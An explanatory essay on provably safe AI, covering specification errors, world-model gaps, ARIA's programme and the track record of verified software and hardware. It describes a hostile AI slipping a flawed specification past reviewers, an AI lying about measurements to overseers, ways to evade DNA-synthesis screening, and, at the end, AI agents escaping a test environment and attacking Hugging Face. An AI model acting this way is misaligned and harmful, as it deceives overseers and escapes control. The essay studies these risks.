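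Proofs that take little effort can still be useful. Anthropic's Boris Cherny had Claude formalize the code of one of the company's programming tools, which led to 16 sets of fixes. A bug is real if engineers can reproduce it in the program, even if nobody reviewed the specification Claude used to find it. Reviewing the specification matters much more when the proof succeeds and people want to rely on it.

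### One program and the rest of the world

Even a narrow safety requirement can be hard to state. Consider the requirement that an encryption program never leak its key. Requiring the program's output to be the same for every key would be too strong, because the key would then be no help in decrypting it. Cryptographers instead require that outsiders with a realistic amount of computing power learn essentially nothing about a message from its encrypted form. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali formalized this idea in 1982, and later definitions also cover attackers who can get the recipient to decrypt other messages. Engineers must then decide what an outsider can observe. If an attacker can measure how long the program takes, a specification that covers only its output may miss a leak.

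These decisions concern one program and a limited set of observations, and experts have made them many times. "This program harms nothing anywhere" is a different kind of requirement, as critics of provable safety have argued in online debates, using an example about ordinary software.

Suppose a program may send requests to other computers on the internet. One of them is an old database server with an undiscovered bug, and a particular series of requests, each of them normal, will make it destroy its data. To prove that the program never harms that server, the prover needs a formal statement that rules out this series. A list of known bugs would not include this one. The statement would have to include an exact description of the server's code and of every other system the program might reach, with all their faults, and nobody has such a description.

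A specification could instead require that the program never affect anything outside itself. That requirement is easy to state, but a program that meets it is useless. Once the program may do anything helpful, the specification has to distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones in systems that its writers have never seen.

Software is the easy case because a server behaves in an exact, reproducible way. An AI system can also cause harm through people, for example by giving accurate advice to someone who misuses it. In biology, even the rules are uncertain, as in the dispute over whether anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless.

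This argument is strong against proofs that a program is harmless to everything else, but much weaker against proofs about the systems that need protection. If the server's owners can prove that no series of requests destroys its data, they don't need to know which programs will send requests or why. In a passage quoted by downes.ca, Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and propose starting with easier and very well-specified challenges, including cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. This approach avoids the critics' problem for each system that has a good specification of its own, but leaves every other system exposed.

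### No known theorem to ask for

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an unfinished dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Its two characters, Alice and Bob, discuss a dangerous AI. Alice keeps adding restrictions until the AI may output only proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier reads each proof, returns a single bit, 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite.

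Bob agrees that this might be safe but considers it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He adds that MIRI's researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". He estimates that with Alice's machine, their field would be perhaps a week or a month further along.

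*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes a debate in which Yudkowsky told the researcher Richard Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem would save the world, he would drop everything else and work on an AI to find it. He thought such a prover might be much easier to build safely than a general AI. But he names no real theorem of this kind. In his example, aliens have promised a well-behaved superintelligence in exchange for a proof. The post proposes a way around this, which is to use a mathematical AI to earn an enormous amount of money and spend it on an international effort to stop dangerous research. That plan might need many theorems, but none of them would state that a powerful AI is safe.

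In these passages, Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows what theorem to ask for, which is a weaker claim than that no suitable theorem exists. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, is more pessimistic about whether one exists. It says that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any such proof relies on assumptions about the real world that may be wrong.

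Events in 2026 mostly support Bob. OpenAI's model settled the Navier–Stokes prize problem, but that did not make AI noticeably easier to control. Still, Bob is looking for a single theorem that would settle everything. "Useless" is too harsh a word for a machine that can prove Signal's encryption code correct, since the people who wanted that guarantee knew what to ask for.

### An AI that writes the specification

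Alice also suggests that a more capable AI might think of the right theorem if people cannot. Bob replies that an AI allowed to choose the theorems has far more ways to influence what people build, and could hide a trick that they fail to spot. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark leaves the choice of theorems to people.

The worry is justified. People can accept proofs from an untrusted prover because a checker can reject bad ones by following fixed rules, but no fixed rule can reject a specification that fails to express what people want. A hostile AI could propose a requirement that sounds exactly right and has a gap like the one about average pressure.

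However, people would have much less to read, about 26,000 lines instead of millions in Signal's case. A team of experts could review that much in a few weeks or months. They would still miss some mistakes, but they could use several other methods to find them.

Reviewers can test the specification itself on cases where people already know the right answer. Trying the tank's literal rule on a run in which the valve opens before the pressure rises would show that the rule was too weak. To catch vacuous theorems, reviewers can demand an example that meets all the conditions. A theorem that assumes 3^x = 5 for a natural number x would fail this test, because no such x exists. Reviewers can also insert a known bug into the program and check whether it violates the specification, as DeepMind did with Signal. If the formal model of a program can run, they can give the model and the real program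 the same random inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this as an easy way to find translation errors, though it cannot show that there are none. All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right cases, or on luck.

A separate AI can also translate the formal statement back into plain language, so that people can compare it with what they meant. This should catch a theorem about the wrong subject, but it is less reliable for small errors. The translation of Bastounis and colleagues' example would probably read "let *n* be the smallest number for which the equation has no solution", which is what the textbook meant, and would again leave out the default value of 0. As they point out, someone also has to check that the return translation is faithful. Asking an AI to judge the specification directly has similar limits. In a study of specifications that language models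 wrote for Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

Reviewers can also have several people or AI systems formalize the same requirement independently, and ask a prover whether the versions are equivalent. A strong prover helps here because, if two versions differ, it can look for a specific case that one allows and the other forbids. For the two versions of Fermat's Last Theorem, it would return a = b = c = 0. People would then have to judge one small example instead of thousands of lines of definitions. The method fails if all the versions contain the same mistake, which is quite likely if they come from similar AI systems. It also fails if the English requirement was already wrong. For example, every faithful formalization of Fefferman's statement would have allowed the external force.

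For requirements like memory safety, these comparisons should eventually produce a specification that experts accept, but this is less clear for harm in general. Suppose two AI systems each define harm for a program that schedules hospital operations. One definition counts patients who die while waiting, and the other counts only injuries during treatment. A prover could quickly find a schedule that satisfies one definition and violates the other. It could not determine which definition is right, and doctors and patients might also disagree about that.

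## The gap between a model and the physical world

A proof that a machine never causes harm is about a model of the machine and its surroundings, even if everyone agrees on what counts as harm. The eight checks on the tank, for instance, could not reveal that sunlight also heats it. Except when hardware fails, a model of software can be nearly exact, because engineers build processors to follow a written description. Other drivers, viruses and the weather are harder to model exactly because they follow no such description.

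### Adding the two risks

A guarantee about a physical system has two parts. A proof establishes that if the model is right, the probability of harm is at most ε. Evidence from the world then supports the claim that the model is wrong with probability at most δ. Harm can happen while the model is right, which contributes at most ε, or while it is wrong, which contributes at most δ even if every failure of the model ends in harm. The total is therefore at most ε + δ. (This δ is the error rate that Dalrymple and colleagues call ε in their formula for *n* steps.)

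Suppose the proof limits accidents to one in a billion per hour (ε), and engineers have watched tanks of this type for a million hours without seeing the model fail. If the model fails with probability δ in each hour, independently, the chance of this record is (1 − δ)^1,000,000. That falls to 5 per cent when δ is about three in a million, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper limit on δ. The bound on the total, ε + δ, is then about 3.001 in a million. A proof that brought ε down to zero would lower this bound by one part in 3,000.

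Bringing δ down to one in a billion the same way would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one tank, or 340 years for a thousand tanks.

If the engineers also saw no accidents in those million hours, they can put the accident rate below three per million hours without any proof, so it is unclear what the proof adds. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this kind of inference for a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. They note that the inference could fail if people started driving more aggressively around such cars.

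A proof is worth having when the evidence for its model is better than the system's own track record. Evidence about the strength of steel comes from every laboratory and building that uses it, and it still applies when someone designs a new controller. Engineers can also test parts separately. Suppose two pressure sensors have each run for a million hours without failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is at most about nine in a trillion, which no direct test could establish. But if one failure in a thousand comes from something that disables both sensors, such as a power cut, the limit rises to about three in a billion. Much of the work is therefore in justifying the assumption that parts fail independently.

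### When someone looks for the model's mistakes

The limit of three in a million assumes that future hours will be like past ones. Suppose the sun heats the tank enough to matter in one hour out of ten million. Engineers would probably never see it happen, and in ordinary use they could ignore it. But a saboteur could use a mirror to direct more sunlight onto the tank. The probability of failure would then be close to 1, and the million hours of observation would not help estimate it because they included no sabotage.

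A controller can cause the same problem without bad intentions. Suppose a planning program searches ten million plans for the cheapest one that the model rates as safe, and the model wrongly rates ten of them as safe. A random pick would land on one of those ten once in a million times. But if the ten are the cheapest because they skip a precaution whose purpose the model doesn't capture, the program will pick one of them every time. A planner that searches more plans needs a better model, because it is more likely to find the plans the model gets wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so they think developers should assume that conditions will change.

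Some proponents of safety proofs argue that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible, because an AI is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires accurate predictions. This doesn't seem to follow. An attacker can choose a plan whose effects are easy to predict, whereas a defender needs a model that is accurate about every plan the attacker might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can use in a proof.

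Their stronger reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and building a formal model at least means writing them down where other people can challenge them.

### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that researchers should not expect strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, he argued, they would get guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. His main evidence was that no such strong guarantee existed for any engineered system, although one would be worth a lot of money.

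Self-driving cars are his test case, because companies have invested heavily in them and people can die when they fail. Engineers use formal verification to check properties of the software, but these checks assume that its model of the road is accurate. Nobody sells a car with a proof that it won't crash, because the sensors give an incomplete and noisy picture and the model of what other road users will do is only approximate.

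Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which had about two billion atoms and which researchers had chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for one year would take about a billion billion times as many cell-minutes, and human cells are also much larger.

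A simulation also requires data on the body's starting state. In 2024 scientists at Google and their colleagues published a map of about a millionth of a human brain. It took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct errors in it by hand. A map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. For misinformation, it isn't even clear what to simulate. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, and the model's builders can't know in advance who will read or hear it.

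These are good reasons to give up on complete simulation, but many proofs do not need it. The tank's invariant covers infinitely many runs without simulating any of them. Similarly, people rely on bridges that no one has modeled atom by atom.

Defenders also replied that the guaranteed safe AI framework requires a limit on the probability of harm, and that this limit can be above zero. Dickson considered such limits much less useful, and his objection is reasonable when the adversary is determined. If each attempt to get a dangerous sequence past a check has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

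### Whether known physics is enough

Citing the physicist Sean Carroll, Omohundro answered Dickson that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The exceptions involve extreme conditions, such as black holes or particle energies above 10^11 electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. To exploit unknown physics, an AI would first have to create such conditions, and overseers could calculate the time and energy required.

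Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, doubted this. Nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts for most everyday objects, so a small disagreement with experiment could go unnoticed. His more important objection was about moving between levels of description. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they often chose these because they matched measurements, without deriving them from anything more fundamental. Habryka thought that a person who knew quantum field theory but had never seen an experiment on water could not predict how it freezes under high pressure.

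Another participant defended Omohundro's physics but was inclined to agree with Habryka about formal verification. Physicists usually know what an approximation leaves out and why they can ignore it. For example, nobody includes the gravity between molecules when calculating the freezing point of water, because its effect is far too small to matter. But a proof also needs a numerical limit on how far the simplified model can differ from the full one, and for most of engineering nobody has derived that limit.

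Omohundro may therefore be right about the laws and still not be much closer to a proof, because the tank's designers knew the laws of nature they needed but overlooked the sun.

Even if a complex system can't be simulated far into the future, a proof can sometimes bound its behavior using an invariant, a quantity that stays constant as the system changes. For example, a spring pulls a weight of mass *m* back with a force of *k* times its displacement *x*. Without friction, the energy ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², where *v* is the speed, is an invariant. If the energy is *E*, the displacement can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), however long the weight keeps moving. Friction only lowers the energy, so the bound still holds.

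The argument fails if something adds energy. If each swing adds 1 per cent to the energy, then after 500 swings the energy is 145 times as large and the swings are 12 times as wide. In 1940, wind added energy to the motion of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge until the bridge twisted itself apart. A safety proof based on a model that left out the wind's effect would still have been valid.

Bridges are also among Omohundro's best examples, because people trust about five million of them. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4 per cent per decade. Omohundro wants engineers to write their design rules in Lean, so that an AI's bridge design comes with a proof that it follows them.

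A critic objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice probably would not withstand powerful adversaries, and proposed modeling more of the ways they could attack. A proof that a design follows the rules would be useful now for designers who mean well but make mistakes.

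A proof also depends on how detailed the model is. After a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024, another critic asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would not lose power. Power sources never fail on a circuit diagram, and a model at the level of basic physics would be too complicated to use. Omohundro accepted that no proof prevents physical failures, but he thought engineers could put limits on how likely they are and how much damage they do.

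### Two theorems about a DNA synthesiser

Both sides of this debate use the example of a DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA from a sequence of letters. A user might enter the genome of a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues propose two very different guarantees for the machine in the same paper.

The ambitious proposal is for an AI to verify that the risk of harm from any given genetic sequence is below a set limit. The world model would have to describe how molecular structures relate to disease, and all of Dickson's objections apply. A sequence might do harm as part of a virus, or after someone inserts it into a human cell with a gene-editing tool.

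The narrow guarantee is that the machine cannot make certain listed pathogens. Suppose it must refuse any order that shares 50 consecutive letters with a genome on the list. Because this rule concerns only strings of letters, a prover can establish that the machine follows it for every possible order without using any biology. Defenders complained that Dickson had attacked the ambitious version and ignored the narrow one. The complaint is only partly fair, because the paper does propose the ambitious version he was responding to.

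The narrow theorem is much easier to prove, but it is easy to get around. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and several groups can stand for the same building block of a protein. If each of a protein's 300 building blocks can be written in three ways, there are about 10^143 ways to write its gene, and nearly all of them avoid a 50-letter match. The rule could compare proteins instead of letters, but an AI can also redesign the protein. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins had got past the screening software that DNA suppliers use. A user could also order harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and join them, or design a pathogen that is on nobody's list.

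Even this theorem needs a little physical modelling, because DNA synthesis sometimes gets a letter wrong. If the machine refused only exact copies of a listed sequence, someone could order one with a single letter changed and look for a faulty copy in which the mistake restored the original. The 50-letter rule leaves enough margin to stop this, but only someone who knows the chemistry would realise that a margin is necessary.

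Omohundro suggested requiring each sequence to carry a digital signature from a body that has judged it safe. The theorem would then be that the machine makes nothing without a valid signature. Unknown sequences are forbidden by default, so nobody has to list the dangerous ones. A committee, rather than the proof, would judge whether a sequence is biologically safe. It can make mistakes and will slow down research, but laboratories that handle dangerous organisms already rely on such committees. The guarantee also requires that nobody can forge a signature or tamper with the machine, and that the physical machine matches the one modelled in the proof.

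### Models that claim less

Another way to reduce δ is to make less specific predictions. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, a world model can return a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. They recommend this for human behaviour, since an accurate model of a person would itself be a general AI.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second. The front driver may do anything except brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. Braking at that limit would stop the front car in 25 metres. The rear car takes half a second to react, covering 10 metres, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, covering another 33. A gap of just over 18 metres is therefore always enough to avoid a collision, and the proof doesn't depend on what the front driver intends.

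If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, the rear car needs 43 metres. The designers can include this case in the set and accept a longer gap, or leave it out and count its probability as part of δ. They can't include every case, because no gap protects against a car that swerves out of the oncoming lane at the last moment. A model that allowed every driver to do anything would rule out every journey. Engineers therefore have to combine sets with probabilities, and they need evidence for each probability.

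An AI using Bayesian methods keeps many theories about the world and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how well it predicts what happens. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used such a calculation to derive limits on the probability of harm.

One kind of limit depends on overseers who keep every theory with a probability above 1 in 10,000, and block any action that is too dangerous according to even one of those theories. Suppose the true theory starts with a probability of 1 in 100. Unlucky data can lower that, but the chance that it ever falls to 1 in 10,000 is at most 1 in 100. (If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its probability never rises, and a standard inequality then limits the chance of a hundredfold increase in that value.) So with at least 99 per cent probability, the overseers always keep the true theory and never allow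 an action that is too dangerous according to it.

The remaining 1 per cent belongs in δ. To reduce it to one in a billion, the overseers would have to take into account theories with a probability of one in a hundred billion, and doing so would presumably rule out almost everything in some cases. There is also no limit if the true theory was never among the candidates. If every theory assumes that only the heater warms the tank, more data will not add the sun's heat to any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is usually infeasible. They suggest using a neural network to estimate the probabilities, with estimates that improve as it gets more computing power, but the guarantee then also depends on how good the estimates are.

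### Noticing that the model is wrong

A machine can sometimes detect while running that its model has failed. ModelPlex, a method Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2014, derives a monitoring program from the model used in the safety proof, along with a proof that the monitor is correct.

The car's monitor would compare each new set of sensor readings with the previous one and check whether the change is possible under the model. If it is, the safety proof still applies. If the front car has just slowed at 12 metres per second squared, which the model rules out, the model is wrong and the monitor switches to a fallback, in this case full braking. The monitor also checks each of the main controller's commands before it takes effect, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody has verified, like the AI behind the filter that Melo and colleagues proposed.

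A monitor can detect a failure only after it has begun. If it checks ten times a second, a car at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres between checks, so the gap has to be longer to allow for that. The fallback, full braking, also relies on a model in which the tyres grip the road, which they may not do on ice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a moving car's controller would itself be dangerous. They want a trustworthy backup system that relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings and can bring the car to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down unless someone verifies it again.

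If the monitor catches 99 out of 100 failures of the model in time, and the fallback works, the risk falls from three in a million to three in a hundred million. This is a large improvement, but someone has to justify the 99 out of 100 figure. The monitor also relies on its sensors. If the tank's pressure sensor is stuck at "low", the monitor won't detect high pressure.

The best-known attempt at this kind of proof for a real safety system concerns ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to warn pilots of a possible collision and tell them to climb or descend. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues proved under what conditions a given instruction would keep two aircraft apart. They compared these conditions with the instructions given by the version of ACAS X current at the time and found cases where the two disagreed. Human experts could then examine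 those cases in simulations.

The theorem assumes that pilots follow the instructions and that nothing on the aircraft breaks. It is a good example of what such proofs can do now. The researchers found potentially dangerous advice in a system meant to save lives, but they did not prove that aircraft will never collide.

### ARIA's programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024, was supposed to be the largest public test of these ideas. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, a separate organisation would develop AI that could use the tools, and other teams would apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains.

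The second part ended first, before ARIA had chosen the team that was to work on it in 2026 and 2027. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. He expected AI companies' own models to have many of the necessary abilities soon, and had already concluded that he would probably reject all the applicants.

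ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for the physical applications, although projects from the first round could finish. It had wanted these projects to demonstrate a safer alternative to offering powerful AI to everyone as a chatbot, but gave up on this partly because companies had made high-risk AI openly available anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

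Ammann's programme has a budget of £59 million, and its results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects at Oxford, York, Birmingham and elsewhere, some of them already closed. Their intended output is a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. These languages are meant to handle uncertainty, whether or not the probabilities are known.

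The most concrete physical project ARIA describes is about the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified places where AI might help. The programme does not appear to have published a guarantee about a physical system yet.

The change of plan means that the hardest part of the original plan has had little testing. It isn't evidence that physical guarantees are impossible, since ARIA did not report that the modelling had failed. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to transport, energy and medical devices. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct.

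### What more intelligence could fix

A more capable AI could narrow some of these gaps by reasoning. It might derive the missing error limits between one level of physics and the next, so that engineers could use a simple model and know how wrong it can be. It might find an invariant for a power grid, as energy is for the spring. It could notice from old accident reports that tanks on south-facing walls fail more often. It could also design machines that need less modelling, for instance by putting the tank in a windowless room. In 2024, Dickson raised an objection about timing, doubting that AI would help much with modelling before it was too late.

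Other gaps can be closed only by new measurements. Suppose two theories fit every observation made so far, but one predicts that an action is safe and the other predicts that it is deadly. No amount of reasoning about the existing data can show which theory is true, although one may look more plausible.

Predicting a physical system also requires measuring its initial conditions. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, predicting ten days further ahead requires measurements about a thousand times as precise. A better theory cannot make up for imprecise measurements. Predicting human behaviour also requires observing it, and people may change their behaviour once they know that an AI is predicting it.

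An AI could make measurement much more efficient by working out which experiment would best distinguish the two theories, or which sensor would reduce δ the most. It might replace a million hours of waiting with a short test under harsher conditions, if it understood the causes of failure well enough to justify the comparison. But some experiments would still be slow, such as finding out whether a treatment causes harm after ten years.

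An AI with laboratories and robots could take many of the measurements itself, but its overseers would then have to trust it in a way they don't have to trust a prover. A proof checker would reject an invalid proof, but if the AI lied about a pressure reading, the checker would still accept a valid proof that used the false value. To catch the lie, the overseers would need their own sensors or would have to repeat the measurement.

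## How verified computer systems have fared in use

Verified software should show what proofs achieve under good conditions, because a model of software can be nearly exact. Some of this software has been in use for more than 15 years, and researchers have spent months looking for bugs in it.

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4, the operating-system core that took 20 person-years to verify, keeps the programs on a computer apart, so that engineers can run untrusted software next to software that matters. Its developers proved that the C code behaves exactly as the specification describes. They also proved that, if engineers set the system up correctly, one program cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or read its secrets without permission. On some processors, a further proof establishes that the compiled machine code does the same as the C code.

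The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a departure from the specification in the 10,000 or so verified lines of code since the team finished the main proof in 2009. Developers have since found defects in unverified versions of seL4, such as the multicore version. They have also found small defects in every kind of unproved code and assumption in the verified versions. The project is judging its own work, but the code is public and anyone could publish a counterexample.

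seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the theorems to apply to a real computer:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct. They mostly handle entry to and exit from seL4.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load seL4 properly and put it in the right starting state.
- The hardware works as the formal model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data, do not change what seL4 does.
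- No other device overwrites seL4's memory. Network cards and disk controllers often write to memory directly, and a faulty one could do this.
- The developers have thought of every condition that ordinary memory access depends on. They proved that seL4 meets the conditions they listed, but Isabelle cannot tell them whether the list is complete.

The list of assumptions used to be longer. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct. The team later removed that assumption on some processors by using automatic tools to check the compiler's output, and once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct. More proof work can therefore shorten the list, and with AI it now takes much less effort. But proofs cannot establish that a particular piece of hardware is free of faults.

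### Testing verified and ordinary compilers

The best evidence that proofs prevent bugs comes from a study that tested verified and unverified compilers in the same way. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one result differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was almost certainly wrong.

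"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing, during which researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of the popular compiler GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, mistranslated a comparison so that 1 was evaluated as greater than 255.

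One of the 11 was CompCert, whose main translation steps come with a Rocq proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. Yang and colleagues found six mistranslations in its front end, which had no proof at the time. Two more mistranslations arose because the formal description of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end, and Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time without finding a mistranslation. The commercial compilers had each failed within a few hours.

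CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC, so it has fewer chances to go wrong, and Csmith's programs contained no text strings or floating-point numbers. But the difference between hours and years is too large for these causes alone to explain.

A smaller trial in April 2026 had a similar result for a program with AI-written proofs. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude attacked the library for a weekend without knowing that it was verified. In 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It found a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program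 uses. The 123 libraries that Claude proved free of crashes are too recent to have a comparable record.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Unlike a compiler, which mostly works alone, a distributed system has to cope with networks, disks and other computers. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each keeps copies of data on several computers, and its developers had proved that its protocol for exchanging updates keeps the copies consistent.

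Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching. None were in the protocols, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's developers had assumed that the operating system would deliver a client's request in one piece, but it sometimes delivers only part, which crashed the server.

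Three bugs were in the verification tools. If IronFleet's prover crashed, a script misread its output and reported that the program had passed, even if the program was supposed to prove a contradiction.

The other two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's code prevents a server from carrying out the same request twice, which matters if the request is a payment. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known their specification omitted this protection and did not think it had to include it.

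Users of four well-known unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year, but Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals because those systems are much larger and have far more users. Encouragingly, the bugs in the verified systems were concentrated in typically a few hundred lines of code. Tests aimed at that code and at the tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Errors in the specifications and proofs

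Encryption libraries have a longer record in everyday use. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years' experience with HACL\*, a verified library that Bhargavan helped to develop and that is used in Firefox and Linux. The library consists of about 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unproved C. Most of the bugs users reported were in the unproved C. Twice, however, the developers found that a specification was wrong and had to change both the code and the proof.

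In February 2026 Bhargavan knew of no bugs in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux. By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unproved code, including one that made Signal fail to decrypt real messages. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant, a missing step in a calculation and a false proof about how the library stores data. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in a verified library from Amazon, but the two projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented what they had proved.

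The recent history of SP1 shows how much an announcement can leave unclear. SP1 is a virtual machine, a program that imitates a processor. It runs another program and produces a short cryptographic proof of the result, so others can accept the result without rerunning the program. Its "chips" are sets of equations, each describing a group of instructions. If the equations allowed a wrong step, someone might be able to prove a false result.

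In October 2025 the developer, Succinct Labs, and the security company Nethermind announced that they had verified SP1's entire core in Lean, a total of 62 instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. The other 11 had various problems:

| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| 3 | No theorem at all |
| 6 | Proofs with unfinished steps; four of these also described reading one byte where the instruction reads two or four |
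| 1 | A vacuous theorem, because a copying error required the same number to be both 0 and 1 |
| 1 | A theorem that left out some valid inputs, and SP1 failed on those inputs |

The last of these is a jump instruction, which adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0, and continues the program at the resulting address. SP1 omitted the step that sets the digit to 0. The theorem assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, which always ends in 0 in binary, so the proof did not cover the inputs for which this step changes the result.

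Testers found the bug with a standard test suite for this type of processor. The bug made SP1 crash rather than certify a false result, and Succinct fixed it. Alex Hicks then had an AI list the conditions of every theorem and judge whether they were reasonable, which exposed the contradictory conditions and the wrong byte counts.

All of these problems can occur even when Lean's kernel works correctly. A user who lists the axioms a theorem depends on in Lean will see a warning about unfinished steps. The wrong byte counts and excluded inputs are harder to notice because someone has to compare the theorem with the processor's manual.

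The 51 correct theorems also have limits that Succinct had disclosed. Each covers a single instruction, and the announcement listed among its unproved assumptions the mechanisms that connect the instructions into a complete run.

### Hardware that did not match its model

seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak. Its developers acknowledge that this is not true, because the model leaves out timing.

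Modern processors save time by starting on instructions before determining whether the program needs them. If the instructions turn out not to be needed, the processor discards their results, but traces may remain in its caches and affect how long later operations take. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit this. On many Intel processors, Meltdown let ordinary programs read memory that the hardware was supposed to protect. A proof based on the processor's manual would still have been valid, because the manual describes the results of instructions and not the traces they leave.

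In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that heavy use of one row of memory cells can change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect they found in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. seL4's developers warned that their proof does not apply if a cosmic ray changes the contents of memory. Unlike cosmic rays, which strike at random, a hostile program can cause such changes deliberately, using only memory it has permission to use, so all its actions would be allowed under an access-control theorem.

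Engineers have responded to both problems. Error-correcting memory repairs many of the changed bits, but not all. For timing leaks, operating-system researchers developed "time protection", measures such as clearing caches before a different program runs. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) presents a formal model of these measures and the hardware they need. Researchers can link this model to seL4's existing proofs.

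The measures work only if the processor supports them. Researchers who tested several Intel-type and Arm processors found that none could clear all the internal state that might leak information, so software could not close some of the channels. A stronger prover would not have helped close them, although it might help engineers design better processors.

### A test environment without a proof

The test environment that AI agents escaped from in July 2026 had no safety proof. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. Kang and Kim, citing OpenAI's report, write that engineers had tested and validated the environment. The agents escaped through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, by combining several previously unknown flaws. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing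 AI models, where they ran code on dozens of production servers and collected login credentials.

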